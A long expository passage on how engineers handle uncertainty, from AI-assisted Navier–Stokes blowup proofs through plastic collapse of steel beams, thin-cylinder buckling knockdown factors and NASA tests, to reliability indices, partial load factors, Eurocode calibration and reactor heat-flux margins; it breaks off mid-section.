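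The proof in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest and is set moving by a smooth force. The vortex spirals inwards while fluid escapes along its axis. Whenever the time left before the singularity falls by a factor of 100, the vortex becomes ten times narrower and its fluid moves slightly more than ten times faster. Its volume shrinks almost a thousandfold, so its energy falls roughly tenfold even as its speed rises without limit.

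The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the idea of building a singularity from an endless series of smooth layers. Their version needed a rough force, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, and OpenAI's system found a way to make it smooth. The mathematician Anders Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, objects that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A mismatch would mean that the computer check does not verify the written argument. The mismatch alone would not invalidate the Lean proof, provided that the theorem stated in Lean is the intended one, which people have to confirm by reading it.

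The force was more controversial. The official wording of the problem allows a force, but Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls this a loophole, and many mathematicians had wanted to know what a fluid does when nothing pushes it. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, another AI company, posted a proof, also produced with heavy use of AI, that the fluid can blow up even without a force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they compute an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. He considers the strategy broadly clear but says the paper needs more work.

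The one gap in the Lean version of this second proof is that it takes the computed solution as given. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that the two mathematicians had not yet released the file containing that solution. They had published only a digital fingerprint of the file and promised to release the file itself soon. Until they do, others can check the reasoning but not the numbers it starts from.

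Neither proof gives engineers a better value for any constant in a turbulence model. The constant 0.09 comes from the average stress in ordinary shear layers, while each proof concerns a flow constructed to behave in an extraordinary way. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, and Quanta Magazine notes that the singularities have no immediate practical consequences.

A proof that every flow stays smooth forever would not have helped either, because averaging would still turn *uv* into *UV* + ⟨*u*′*v*′⟩, and the last term would still be unknown. To replace the measured 0.3, a theorist would have to calculate the average stress in a shear layer directly from the equations. The result would be right only for that kind of layer, because, as the two jets show, no single set of these constants fits every flow.

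## Why do some structures stand although the calculation is wrong, and others fail below the calculated load?

A calculation for a steel frame can be wrong about the force in every beam and still produce a safe building. Some thin cylinders, however, have collapsed at a tenth of the load that a mathematically correct theory predicts. The difference depends on how a part behaves after it reaches its limit.

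### Stresses in real buildings

In 1929 British engineers set up the Steel Structures Research Committee because they thought the rules for steel buildings were too conservative. New Steel Construction's *More from the history of steel design code development* recounts that the committee's first report, in 1931, set out current practice without any new research, and that this practice went into the British Standard BS 449. The committee then measured the stresses in existing buildings and found that they agreed poorly with the stresses designers had calculated, although the buildings were sound. John Baker, its technical officer, called the design method "almost entirely irrational and therefore incapable of refinement".

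Much of the error came from the joints. Designers assumed that each beam rested on its columns with its ends free to turn. Real joints were riveted or bolted, and often cased in concrete, so they resisted turning. The ends of the beam therefore took part of the bending and passed some of it to the columns.

In 1936 the committee published a new method based on its research, but few designers liked it. Baker (1949) reported concluding that the elastic behaviour of such frames, while the steel still springs back, was too complicated to give a simple rational method. So he began to study what happens after the steel yields, up to collapse.

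### A beam with fixed ends

Engineers measure how strongly a load bends a beam at each point by the moment, a force multiplied by a distance. As the moment rises, yielding spreads inwards from the outer layers of the steel, as in Stromeyer's rectangular beam. Once the whole depth has yielded, the moment there can rise no further and has reached its limit, the full plastic moment, *M*. The beam continues to resist with that moment, but it turns at that point like a stiff hinge.

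Suppose a beam of length *L* carries an even load of *w* per metre, and solid walls hold both ends so that they cannot turn. A designer who wrongly assumes free ends finds no moment at the ends and *wL*²/8 at the middle. Setting the latter equal to *M* gives the load he will allow:

*w* = 8*M*/*L*²

In the real beam, the moments at the end and at the middle add up to *wL*²/8. While the steel is elastic, each end takes *wL*²/12 and the middle takes *wL*²/24, so the ends yield first, at a load of 12*M*/*L*². The beam does not fall, because a beam with a hinge at each end is still a beam. Any further load raises only the moment at the middle. Collapse needs a third hinge there, when the end and the middle both resist with *M*:

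*wL*²/8 = 2*M*, so *w* = 16*M*/*L*²

For a 6-metre beam with a full plastic moment of 100 kilonewton-metres, the moments develop as follows (ignoring the short transition as each section yields):

| Load (kN per metre) | Moment at each end (kN·m) | Moment at the middle (kN·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2, the designer's limit | 67 | 33 |
| 33.3, ends yield | 100 | 50 |
| 44.4, collapse | 100 | 100 |

At a load of 22.2, the designer expects a bending moment of 0 at the ends of the beam and 100 at the middle. His calculated moment is wrong at every point along the beam, but the beam will carry twice that load.

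In 1914, the Hungarian engineer Gábor Kazinczy tested two steel beams much like this one, each about 6 metres long, with their ends embedded in heavy abutments (Heyman, 2010, *Plastic Theory*). He loaded them with layers of bricks and concluded that such a beam collapses only after it has yielded in three places.

### The lower-bound theorem

The Soviet engineer Aleksei Gvozdev proved the lower-bound theorem of plasticity in 1936, and Western engineers proved it again around 1950. According to the theorem, a ductile structure will carry a load if any set of internal forces balances that load and nowhere exceeds the yield strength. These need not be the real forces, so a designer who gets the real ones wrong still produces a safe structure if the assumed forces meet both conditions, although a poor choice wastes steel.

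The beam shows why. Imagine it at the moment of collapse, with each half tilting through a small angle *θ*. The end hinges turn by *θ* each and the middle hinge by 2*θ*. The middle drops by *θL*/2, so the load drops by *θL*/4 on average and does work equal to its total, *wL*, times that distance. The hinges absorb *M* times the angle through which they turn:

*wL*²*θ*/4 = *Mθ* + 2*Mθ* + *Mθ* = 4*Mθ*

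This again gives the collapse load of 16*M*/*L*². The designer's assumed moments balance his load, so in the same movement the work done by that load must equal the work the moments absorb (the principle of virtual work). His end moments are zero and his middle moment is *M*, so they absorb only 2*Mθ*, and his load is 8*M*/*L*².

Any other moments he imagined, if none exceeded *M*, could absorb no more than 4*Mθ*, so they could not balance more than the collapse load. The same comparison works for a frame of any shape, because in a real collapse every hinge resists with its full strength, and imagined moments can at most equal that.

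The argument does not depend on how the beam came to carry its forces. If one wall sinks by about 23 millimetres, the moment at the other end of a typical steel beam of this size and strength rises by about 33 kilonewton-metres, from 67 to 100 under the designer's load. That end then yields and turns slightly, but the collapse load is still 44.4 kilonewtons per metre.

A brittle beam of the same strength and stiffness would crack at that end and might collapse. The theorem therefore requires ductility. The hinges must keep their full strength while they turn, as they do in mild steel but not in cast iron. Some materials, such as the loose waste in certain mine dams, lose most of their strength once they start to give way. For these, a balanced set of forces doesn't guarantee that the structure will stand.

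No part may buckle either, which restricts the old method of designing steel frames. Beams with stiff joints bend the columns that hold them, and a bent column buckles more easily. The columns therefore needed a separate check, even though the designer's wrong assumption was safe for the beams.

Heyman also applied the theorem to masonry, where finding one line of thrust that lies inside an arch is enough to show that the arch will stand, although nobody knows where the real line runs. Stone does not stretch, but a joint between two stones can open on one side and turn like a hinge while the other side still carries the load, which has the same effect as yielding in steel.

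### Hambly's stool

Better measurements would not have made the old calculation accurate, because the real forces in a frame depend on details too small to control. Edmund Hambly, a president of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, illustrated this with a stool. *Design Calculations & Real Behaviour (Hambly's Paradox)* (Serban, 2013) starts with a man weighing 600 newtons who sits in the centre of a three-legged stool, so that each leg carries 200 newtons. What load should each leg be able to carry if the stool has four?

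The balance of forces alone does not determine the load on each leg of the stool. The four loads must add up to 600 newtons and must not tip the stool, which for a square stool requires only that legs at opposite corners carry equal loads. Each leg could therefore carry 150 newtons, which is the obvious answer, or one opposite pair could carry 300 newtons per leg and the other pair nothing. *On Hambly's Paradox* (2020) uses the stool to show how hard it is to assess any structure with more members than it needs.

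To find the real forces, an engineer would have to know how much each leg shortens and how flat the floor is. If the seat is stiff and the legs are wooden, 400 millimetres long and 30 millimetres thick, each leg shortens by less than a hundredth of a millimetre under 150 newtons. A leg that is 0.034 millimetres too short, about a third of the thickness of a sheet of paper, carries no load. The opposite leg then carries none either, and the other two carry 300 newtons each. A seat that flexes allows a larger gap, but no carpenter works precisely enough for an engineer to predict the forces, and the forces change whenever someone moves the stool.

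A careful designer therefore makes every leg strong enough for 300 newtons, so adding a fourth leg raises the strength required of each from 200 to 300. She needs the extra strength only if the legs are brittle or likely to buckle. Suppose each leg can carry 200 newtons, or 800 in all. If the legs squash gradually at that load, the two that touch the floor first shorten until the others touch too, and the stool holds the man. By the theorem, even legs that could each carry 150 newtons would be just strong enough. If the legs snap instead, the first two break when only 400 newtons of the man's weight is on the stool, and it falls even though the combined strength of its legs is a third greater than his weight.

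### Thin cylinders

Rocket bodies, silos and drinks cans are thin cylinders, and squeezing them end to end can make them buckle. Between about 1900 and 1960, theorists worked out the stress at which this should happen. For a cylinder of radius *R* and wall thickness *t*, in a metal of stiffness *E*, the classical result is:

σ = 0.605 *E* *t*/*R*

The number 0.605 comes from the theory and from how much ordinary metals bulge sideways when squeezed, not from fitting to data. NASA's *Buckling of Thin-Walled Circular Cylinders* (2020) reports that when aircraft designers began to use thin shells in the late 1920s, some cylinders buckled in tests at 10 percent of the theoretical load. The results also varied widely, even when one researcher tested supposedly identical cylinders.

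With no theory that matched, engineers fitted a curve near the bottom of the test results. NASA published it in 1965 as a knockdown factor, a number below one that multiplies the classical stress:

γ = 1 − 0.901(1 − e^(−φ)), where φ = √(*R*/*t*)/16

For an *R*/*t* of 500, φ is 1.40 and γ is 0.32. The factor γ falls from 0.58 at an *R*/*t* of 100 to 0.22 at 1,000, so thinner walls take a larger reduction in calculated load. NASA recommends the formula for *R*/*t* below 1,500.

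Consider an aluminium cylinder with an *R*/*t* of 500, a stiffness of 70,000 newtons per square millimetre and a yield strength of 300. Three ways of finding its strength give very different answers:

| Basis | Stress at failure (N/mm²) |
|---|---|
| Yield strength | 300 |
| Classical buckling theory | 85 |
| Classical theory with the knockdown factor | 27 |

A designer who used the lower-bound theorem here would overestimate the strength elevenfold, even though the calculated forces balance the load and stay below yield. Classical theory with a factor of safety of 1.4, as used for spacecraft, would allow a stress of 61 newtons per square millimetre, more than twice what the poorer cylinders can take. Spacecraft designers also apply the knockdown factor, which reduces the allowable stress at limit load to about 19 newtons per square millimetre.

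A drinks can is within the range of the formula. Multiplying the classical stress by the area of the wall gives a buckling load of 3.8*Et*², whatever the radius. For an aluminium wall 0.1 millimetres thick, this is about 2,700 newtons, the weight of 270 kilograms. The can's *R*/*t* of 330 gives a knockdown factor of 0.39, which reduces the load to the weight of 105 kilograms. Most adults can stand on an empty can if they step onto it carefully, but it collapses at once if somebody presses a dent into its side.

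### Dents smaller than the wall is thick

The dent also explains the tests. A smooth curved wall resists buckling because it can't bulge without stretching. Once it has folded into a pattern of dents, it can bend further with very little stretching, and it carries only a fraction of its former load. In 1941 Theodore von Kármán and Hsue-shen Tsien showed that these folded shapes can be in equilibrium at loads well below the classical buckling load. A small push is enough to make a cylinder snap into one of them. In 1950 L. H. Donnell and C. C. Wan calculated how an uneven wall provides that push.

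The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter had by then worked out the general mathematics in a thesis of 1945, although the US Air Force did not publish its English translation until 1970. For ripples of height *d* in an especially harmful pattern, running round the cylinder like those on a vacuum-cleaner hose, his theory gives the remaining fraction of the classical load, γ, as:

(1 − γ)² = 2.48 (*d*/*t*) γ

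| Height of ripples ÷ wall thickness | Fraction of classical load left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

Because of the square on the left, the loss of strength at first grows with the square root of the ripple's height, so even tiny ripples do substantial harm. A ripple one hundredth as high as the wall is thick reduces the strength by 15 percent. In a drinks can, that ripple would be one thousandth of a millimetre high. Real dents seldom follow the worst pattern, but they are often much larger than this. They also differ from one cylinder to the next, which accounts for the scatter.

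NASA's monograph lists other causes, most of them smaller. The fixtures that hold the ends of a cylinder stop it from widening there and bend the wall slightly, which can lower the buckling load by 10 to 20 percent. In one study, a slightly uneven end surface lowered the buckling load by 3 to 5 percent by itself, but by less than 1 percent in a cylinder that already had measured dents.

The classical theory is therefore correct for a perfect cylinder. Its errors for real cylinders are dangerous, while the steel designer's were harmless, because the two structures behave differently past their limits. When a section of a steel beam yields, it keeps carrying its share of the load while other sections take up more. A buckled patch of a cylinder sheds most of its load to the wall next to it, which is already near its own limit and buckles too.

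### What the old tests were worth

The curve behind the knockdown factor is far less well founded than the lower-bound theorem, although engineers also call it a lower bound. NASA says only that it lies below most of the data. These came mainly from about 200 compression tests between 1928 and 1960, on cylinders of steel, aluminium alloys and plastic film. For much of that period, experimenters wanted figures for design rather than an explanation of why cylinders buckled. Until about 1950 they did not recognise how much small dents mattered, so they had little reason to control them. Cylinders made and tested with great care often reach 70 to 90 percent of the classical load.

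Engineers also applied the curve to structures for which there were few tests. NASA recommended a modified version for cylinders whose walls have different stiffness lengthwise and around the circumference, such as those wound from glass fibre. The evidence came from tests on three cylinders of aluminium and reinforced plastic and nine of glass fibre and epoxy.

Rocket designers mostly use cylinders with a grid of ribs on the inside. The ribs make the wall act as if it were thicker, so dents weaken it less. Even for these cylinders, the official advice was inconsistent. Hilburger, in *Developing the Next Generation Shell Buckling Design Factors and Technologies*, found that one NASA document recommended a factor of 0.75 and another 0.65, although the two dated from about the same time and had an author in common. Each factor was based on the lowest results from a different set of tests.

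Hilburger reviewed the test reports and recommended leaving out two of them. One contained the lowest result in his table, 0.68, for a cylinder with diagonal ribs. Some cylinders in that series had buckled locally between the ribs, despite a calculated margin of 40 percent against local buckling, and the report did not explain why. A former engineer at the company told him that colleagues had argued over whether to publish those results. The other report gave loads about 20 percent below those from very similar NASA tests, also without explanation.

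When designers base their rule on the lowest test results, a single bad test can add weight to every later rocket. Leaving out an unexplained low result is also risky, because whatever caused it may happen again. Hilburger objected that the reports did not contain enough information to tell whether a low result came from a bad test or from something that would recur.

### Full-scale tests

In 2007 NASA began a project to replace the old factors. Its engineers tested eight ribbed cylinders 8 feet across, then two that were 27.5 feet across, as wide as the Space Shuttle's fuel tank. They welded each large cylinder together from eight leftover tank panels. According to NASA, black and white dots covered the outside, and 20 high-speed cameras used them to track tiny movements of the wall while a machine pressed down with almost a million pounds of force.

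Lovejoy, Hilburger and Gardner, in *Test and Analysis of Full-Scale 27.5-Foot-Diameter ... Cylinders*, report that the first large cylinder carried well over its predicted buckling load without failing. It was pressurized with air, and the team worried about what would happen when it burst, so they stopped, reduced the load and the pressure, and then loaded it until it buckled.

The second cylinder, loaded in compression and bending together, buckled at 0.82 of the classical load. The computer model, which included a scan of the cylinder's dents, had predicted 0.74, and the existing guideline gave 0.54. The cylinder was thus about 50 percent stronger than the guideline allowed, though the comparison is approximate because the guideline's figure was for a cylinder with heavy ribs all round, and this one had them on only some panels.

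The model's error was on the safe side, but at 10 percent it was larger than the 5 percent that NASA regards as normal for its best models. Lovejoy and colleagues looked for the cause mainly in the first cylinder, where thin areas of skin near the welds had buckled between the ribs earlier than the model predicted. Adding the stresses left by forming and welding the panels, which a scan of the wall's shape does not record, brought the calculated strains closer to the measured ones.

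NASA said that the new standards could cut a launch vehicle's weight by 20 percent. The tests make that figure plausible for a wall whose thickness depends on buckling. If the skin and ribs shrink in proportion, the classical load varies as the square of their thickness, so raising the factor from 0.54 to 0.82 allows a wall √(0.54/0.82), or 0.81, times as thick, which is 19 percent lighter. The saving would be smaller for parts whose size depends on something other than buckling.

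### The 2020 revision

The revised monograph keeps the old formula for early design and for parts where buckling is not critical, and adds two other methods. One combines Koiter's theory with simpler estimates, and designers had already used it for the Shuttle's fuel tank. The other is a detailed computer model that includes the dents. Engineers had used such models for the casings of the Shuttle's booster rockets, where they saved weight and allowed the vehicle to stand on the launch pad in stronger winds.

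A designer who wants to rely on a model has to know a cylinder's dents before it is built. Designers can estimate them because cylinders from the same factory tend to have similar flaws. A cylinder welded from eight panels, for example, usually comes out slightly oval, with eight waves round the circumference and smaller waves in multiples of eight. Engineers can measure this pattern on existing cylinders and assume it for the next. The monograph accepts a design verified by analysis only if tests have validated the model, with a goal of agreement within 10 percent, and if the model includes either the worst dents expected or those measured.

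The project has also produced new knockdown factors from such models. *On the Development of Shell Buckling Knockdown Factors* (Hilburger, 2018) separates the effects of dents, uneven loading, ribs, welds and local buckling of the skin. A designer can therefore drop the factor for an effect once the model includes it, which avoids counting the effect twice. In a trial design, a simple formula, a model of the perfect cylinder and a model with measured dents gave final strengths within 4 percent of each other.

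Other studies support this. *Derivation of knockdown factors for grid-stiffened cylinders considering various shell thickness ratios* analyzed two rib patterns numerically and found knockdown factors that were all higher than NASA's earlier ones for shell thickness ratios from 100 to 400. *Test and Analysis of a Buckling-Critical Large-Scale Sandwich Composite Cylinder* found very good agreement between computer predictions and a test of an 8-foot cylinder with a honeycomb core.

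Kwapien (2026) finds that designers of metal propellant tanks still rely on factors from older structures or from tests on cylinders without internal pressure. A tank in flight is usually pressurised, which pushes dents outwards and raises the buckling load. The old factors therefore underestimate the tank's strength, and it is built with more metal than it needs.

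## Can probability theory replace the factor of safety?

Engineers cannot calculate a real cylinder's chance of buckling from NASA's old knockdown curve, or a structure's chance of failure from an ordinary factor of safety. In 1947 the engineer Alfred Freudenthal argued in *The Safety of Structures* that engineers should calculate the factor from how much strengths and loads vary and the chance of failure they are willing to accept. Freudenthal (1956) set out procedures for doing this that also took costs into account. In 1966 Freudenthal, Garretts and Shinozuka, reporting for a committee of American civil engineers, related the chance of failure to the conventional factor.

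### Two roofs with the same factor

The National Bureau of Standards' *NBS Special Publication 577* (1980) compares two roofs designed for the same snow, a heavy concrete slab on beams and a thin folded plate. Most of the load on the slab is its own weight, which a designer can estimate closely, while most of the load on the thin roof is snow, which is much harder to predict. If both designers use the same allowable stress, the thin roof is more likely to fail.

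Suppose each roof has an average strength of 300 units and the heaviest load in its lifetime averages 150, so both have a factor of safety of 2. The strength has a standard deviation of 30 for both roofs. That load has a standard deviation of 30 on the heavy roof and 60 on the thin one.

A roof fails if its margin, strength minus load, drops below zero. The average margin is 150. If strength and load vary independently, the squares of their standard deviations add, so for the heavy roof the margin has a standard deviation of:

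√(30² + 30²) = 42.4

Dividing the average margin by this number gives the reliability index, *β*:

*β* = (300 − 150) / 42.4 = 3.5

If strength and load both follow bell curves, the margin does too, and the chance that it falls 3.5 standard deviations below its average is about 1 in 5,000. For the thin roof, the standard deviation of the margin is 67.1, the index is 2.2 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 80. The thin roof is about 60 times as likely to fail as the heavy one, although both have the same factor of safety. To reach the heavy roof's index, the thin roof would need an average strength of 387, which is a factor of safety of 2.6.

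Reliability indices for real structural members usually lie between 2 and 6, according to *Load and resistance factor design*, and each extra unit cuts the chance of failure very roughly tenfold. The actual reduction is 17-fold from 2 to 3 and 43-fold from 3 to 4.

### Splitting the factor

The most likely combination of load and strength that makes the heavy roof fail is 225 for both. An engineer can therefore replace the factor of 2 with two partial factors, one for each source of uncertainty. The load factor is 225/150, or 1.5, and the strength factor is 300/225, or 1.33.

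Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, gives the general method. The engineer starts from the average load and adds its standard deviation, multiplied by the target index and by the load's share of the uncertainty. For the heavy roof this is 150 + 30 × 3.54 × (30/42.4), which comes to 225. Applying the same target to both roofs gives these factors:

| | Heavy roof | Thin roof |
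|---|---|---|
| Factor on load | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| Factor on strength | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Both multiplied | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Factors in codes are usually smaller because designers apply them to values that are already cautious. A code might start from a material strength that 95 percent of samples exceed and a snow load with a 1 in 50 chance of being exceeded in any year.

Partial factors also deal with loads that oppose each other, where a single factor can be badly misleading. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, the weight of a structure squeezes its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side of the base with 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can resist 200, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20 percent, the pull becomes 600, the net pull reaches 200 and the reserve is gone. The Bureau's rule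 for this case multiplies the weight by 0.9 and the wind by 1.3:

1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400 = 290

This exceeds 200, so the designer has to change the structure.

When several loads vary, designing for the sum of their worst values is wasteful. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, considers a column supporting six floors, each of which is full 1 percent of the time. If the floors fill independently and their loads change every hour, the chance that all six are full at once at any time in 50 years is less than one in a million. Codes therefore generally combine one load at its lifetime maximum with the others at more ordinary values. In the Bureau's combination for strong wind, for example, the wind load is multiplied by 1.3 and the load from people and furniture by only 0.5.

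### Where the American factors came from

In the summer of 1979, Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell worked at the National Bureau of Standards to find load factors that would suit every common building material. NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a later account by Ellingwood, describes the factors of safety used until then as value judgements based on experience. American concrete designers already used separate factors of 1.4 for dead load (the weight of the building) and 1.7 for live load (people, furniture and stored goods), but committees had chosen those by judgement too.

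The four engineers began by gathering statistics on loads and materials, a stage that Galambos, Ellingwood and colleagues (1982), in *Probability Based Load Criteria*, describe. They then calculated the reliability index of beams, columns, walls and welds designed to the codes of the day. The typical values, over a 50-year life, became their targets:

| Loads on the member | Target index | Chance of failure on bell curves |
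|---|---|---|
| Dead plus live, or dead plus snow | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| Combinations with wind | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Combinations with earthquake | 1.75 | 1 in 25 |

Next they looked for load factors that would reproduce these indices as evenly as possible. This process is called calibration. For an ordinary floor it led to a rule that American engineers still use:

*φR* ≥ 1.2*D* + 1.6*L*

*D* is the dead load, *L* the live load, *R* the calculated strength and *φ* a factor below one for the material and the failure mode. If *φ* is 0.9, a beam carrying 80 kilonewtons of dead load and 20 of live load needs a strength of 142 kilonewtons, while one carrying 20 of dead load and 80 of live load needs 169. The designer gets a larger margin where the load is less certain, without having to calculate a probability.

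The four engineers used their model to estimate how safe existing designs were, and aimed to make new ones about equally safe. The calculation did not determine how safe a building ought to be. They had some reason to accept the existing level, since Thoft-Christensen reports that structural failures killed an average of about 14 people a year in Britain in the early 1970s, about half of them during construction. But basing the target on existing designs also preserves any waste in them.

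It also preserves oddities. A 1 in 25 chance of failure in an earthquake looks alarming, although "failure" here means that one member reaches its limit, not that the building falls. The Bureau's report offers possible explanations, including hidden caution in the simplified earthquake calculations and excessive margins for ordinary loads. It leaves the difference between the earthquake and ordinary figures in place, on the grounds that the whole profession should settle the matter.

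The way a code writer averages the reliability of existing designs affects the target reliability for a new code. Suppose existing codes produce equal numbers of members with reliability indices of 2.5 and 4.5, for an average of 3.5. Thoft-Christensen recommends averaging the failure probabilities instead, which gives about 1 in 320, or an index of 2.7, because the weaker members account for nearly all the risk. The resulting code is cheaper to build to, but he accepts it only if the least reliable members have performed well in service.

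### Checks on the Eurocodes

The Eurocodes, Europe's common design standards, set a target reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which means a chance of failure of about 1 in 14,000. The target is 4.3 where failure would have severe consequences and 3.3 where the consequences would be slight. Vrouwenvelder points out that the target ignores the cost of extra safety, although in theory it should take this into account, and that the code does not explain whether the number was based on economics or human safety.

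Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, calculated the reliability index for 810 design situations in steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. Countries can choose among three versions of the load formula, which gave average indices of 3.74, 3.51 and 3.48, all below the target. The version with the highest average was also the least consistent, with indices from 2.4 to 4.5, or chances of failure from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000.

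Much of the inconsistency arises because the Eurocodes use one factor, 1.5, for every load that varies. Köhler and colleagues looked for separate factors that would bring the indices as close as possible to 3.8:

| Load | Present factor | Trial factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| People, furniture and goods | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

With the trial factors, the standard deviation of the indices fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Köhler and colleagues call these values preliminary and don't conclude that snowy roofs in Europe are about to collapse. After about 20 years of use, nobody has reported a higher failure rate in countries that chose the less conservative formulas. This is weak evidence, because an index of 3.5 instead of 3.8 roughly triples a very small chance of failure, and if most collapses have other causes, even a tripling would be hard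 to see in the records.

### Hidden safety

A building may also be safer than its factors of safety alone would make it, because the design formulas are conservative. Engineers call this hidden safety. In the figures Köhler and colleagues used, a steel beam is on average 15 percent stronger in bending than the standard formula predicts, and an aluminium one 27 percent stronger.

The reserve hidden in a design formula becomes a problem when someone improves the formula. *Structural design code of the 21th century*, from the Technical University of Munich, explains why. A more accurate model lets designers use less material, which removes the reserve and lowers reliability. But its predictions also scatter less, which raises reliability, and either effect can be larger.

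Suppose a beam must have a calculated strength of 300, and its load averages 150 with a standard deviation of 30. The old formula is cautious but imprecise, so the real strength averages 345 with a standard deviation of 60, and the reliability index is 2.9. A new formula is right on average, so the real strength averages 300. If the new formula also cuts the standard deviation of the strength to 30, the index rises to 3.5. If it cuts it only to 50, the index falls from 2.9 to 2.6, and the beam is less safe than under the old formula.

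*On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) proposes ways to adjust the partial factors when a new model replaces an old one, using the Eurocodes' wind and traffic loads as case studies. Teichgräber aims to save material without reducing overall safety. The construction industry in the European Union uses about three tonnes of material per inhabitant each year, so even a small surplus in the factors matters. He also wants codes to give credit for redundancy, since designers currently check each member separately even though a frame may survive the loss of one.

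### Tails that nobody has observed

All these probabilities depend on the extreme ends, or tails, of the distributions, where there are hardly any data. For the heavy roof, the chance of a load above 270 is about 1 in 32,000 under the bell curve. It is about 1 in 900 under a lognormal curve with the same average and standard deviation, which is skewed towards high values. Yet the two curves almost agree on the chance of a load above 180, which is 16 percent under the bell curve and 15 percent under the lognormal. Fifty records would rarely show which curve was right.

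If the engineer assumes that both strength and load are lognormal, and changes nothing else, the roof's calculated chance of failure is about 1 in 1,400 instead of 1 in 5,000.

Calibration against existing buildings removes part of this error. A code writer who assumes lognormal curves also calculates lower reliability indices for those buildings and so sets a lower target, and the resulting factors change much less than the probabilities do. This works as long as the new structure resembles the old ones, but the errors no longer cancel if its safety depends mainly on a different load whose distribution has a different tail.

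In early versions of the method, the index also depended on how engineers wrote the equation for failure, a weakness they have since fixed. The National Bureau of Standards calculated the index of one steel beam in two ways from the same data. Comparing the beam's bending strength with the bending moment gave 3.97, and comparing the steel's yield stress with the applied stress gave 4.28. Assuming bell curves, that difference would change the calculated chance of failure nearly fourfold. The later method first divides each variable by its standard deviation. The index is then the distance from the average values to the nearest combination of values that causes failure, which is the same however the equation is written. For this beam it is 5.14.

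### What a notional probability means

The Bureau's report calls such probabilities "notional" and says they are useful, at best, for comparing designs. A critic might reasonably ask why anyone should calculate a probability that does not predict how many buildings will fail.

Vrouwenvelder interprets the probability as a degree of belief. Engineers seldom have enough data to treat it as a frequency, but they still have to decide how thick to make a beam. Treating both natural scatter and lack of knowledge as uncertainty of the same kind lets them combine the two and revise the result when they learn more.

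Suppose a test on the finished heavy roof shows that its strength is exactly 300. Only the load is now uncertain, so the index rises from 3.5 to 150/30, or 5. If the test shows 250 instead, the index falls to 100/30, or 3.3, because the roof is weaker than the engineer expected, even though she now knows its strength. A fixed factor of safety has no comparable way to account for the uncertainty that the test removes.

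Two competent engineers may still hold different beliefs, so committees publish standard distributions for everyone to use. This makes the results comparable, but not necessarily correct. The index is therefore good evidence of which of two similar roofs is safer, but poor evidence that 1 building in 14,000 will fail.

### Mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the builders followed the drawings and that the drawings were right. In their 1976 study of structural safety, *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, Matousek and Schneider examined about 800 failures from insurance companies' files and concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of them. *Causes of structural failures with steel structures* (2017), which draws on more than 400 cases from four centuries, attributes most failures to gross human error rather than to an unlucky combination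 of normal variations. Thoft-Christensen cites a study of 120 building failures in which more than 60 percent were due to inexperience.

He defines a gross error as a fundamental mistake in planning, design, construction, maintenance or use that could cause a failure. Such a mistake replaces the probability curve with a different one, rather than producing an extreme value in the tail of the original. In his example, steel with an average strength of 380 newtons per square millimetre carries a load that averages 230, and the reliability index is 3.02. If someone delivers a weaker grade, averaging 280, the index drops to 1.00 and the chance of failure rises from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 6.

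Probability theory can include a mistake of this kind if engineers know how often it happens. If 1 delivery in 100 is wrong, the overall chance of failure is:

0.99 × 0.0013 + 0.01 × 0.16 = 0.0029, or about 1 in 350

Perfect inspection would return the chance of failure to the original 1 in 800. In this case, making the member 10 percent stronger would reduce it further, to about 1 in 1,500, because the added strength protects against heavy loads as well as weak steel. So a margin can cover some mistakes, as it did for Roebling's bad wire. It helps much less if the designer has overlooked a failure mode, because the extra strength may be in the wrong place.

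Engineers rarely know how often people make each mistake. Vrouwenvelder reports that reliability analysis and quality assurance are still practised separately, and that a useful link between reliability analysis and the study of human error is far off. For hazards that someone forgot or never imagined, codes rely on robustness, meaning that damage to one part should not bring down the whole structure, whatever the cause. A designer can check whether a building would survive the loss of a column without estimating how likely that loss is.

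Doorn and Hansson conclude in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011) that the two methods complement each other. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure achieves. But in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure, and they consider safety factors indispensable against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Building codes support this conclusion, since committees use probabilities to divide up a margin sensibly but still rely largely on experience to set its overall size.

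### Cooling a reactor

Nuclear engineers combine the methods when they decide how much power to draw from a reactor's fuel. In a pressurised-water reactor, water flows past thin metal tubes filled with uranium fuel. A little boiling on the tubes improves cooling, because the bubbles carry heat away and stir the water. But above a certain heat flux (the heat leaving each square metre of surface per second), the bubbles merge into a film of steam. The film carries heat away poorly, so the tube's temperature jumps and the metal may fail.

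No theory accurately predicts this critical heat flux for a bundle of fuel rods. Engineers build dummy bundles with electric heaters, raise the power until the temperature jumps, and fit a correlation to the results. The required margin is a minimum ratio of the critical heat flux predicted by the correlation to the highest heat flux in the reactor.

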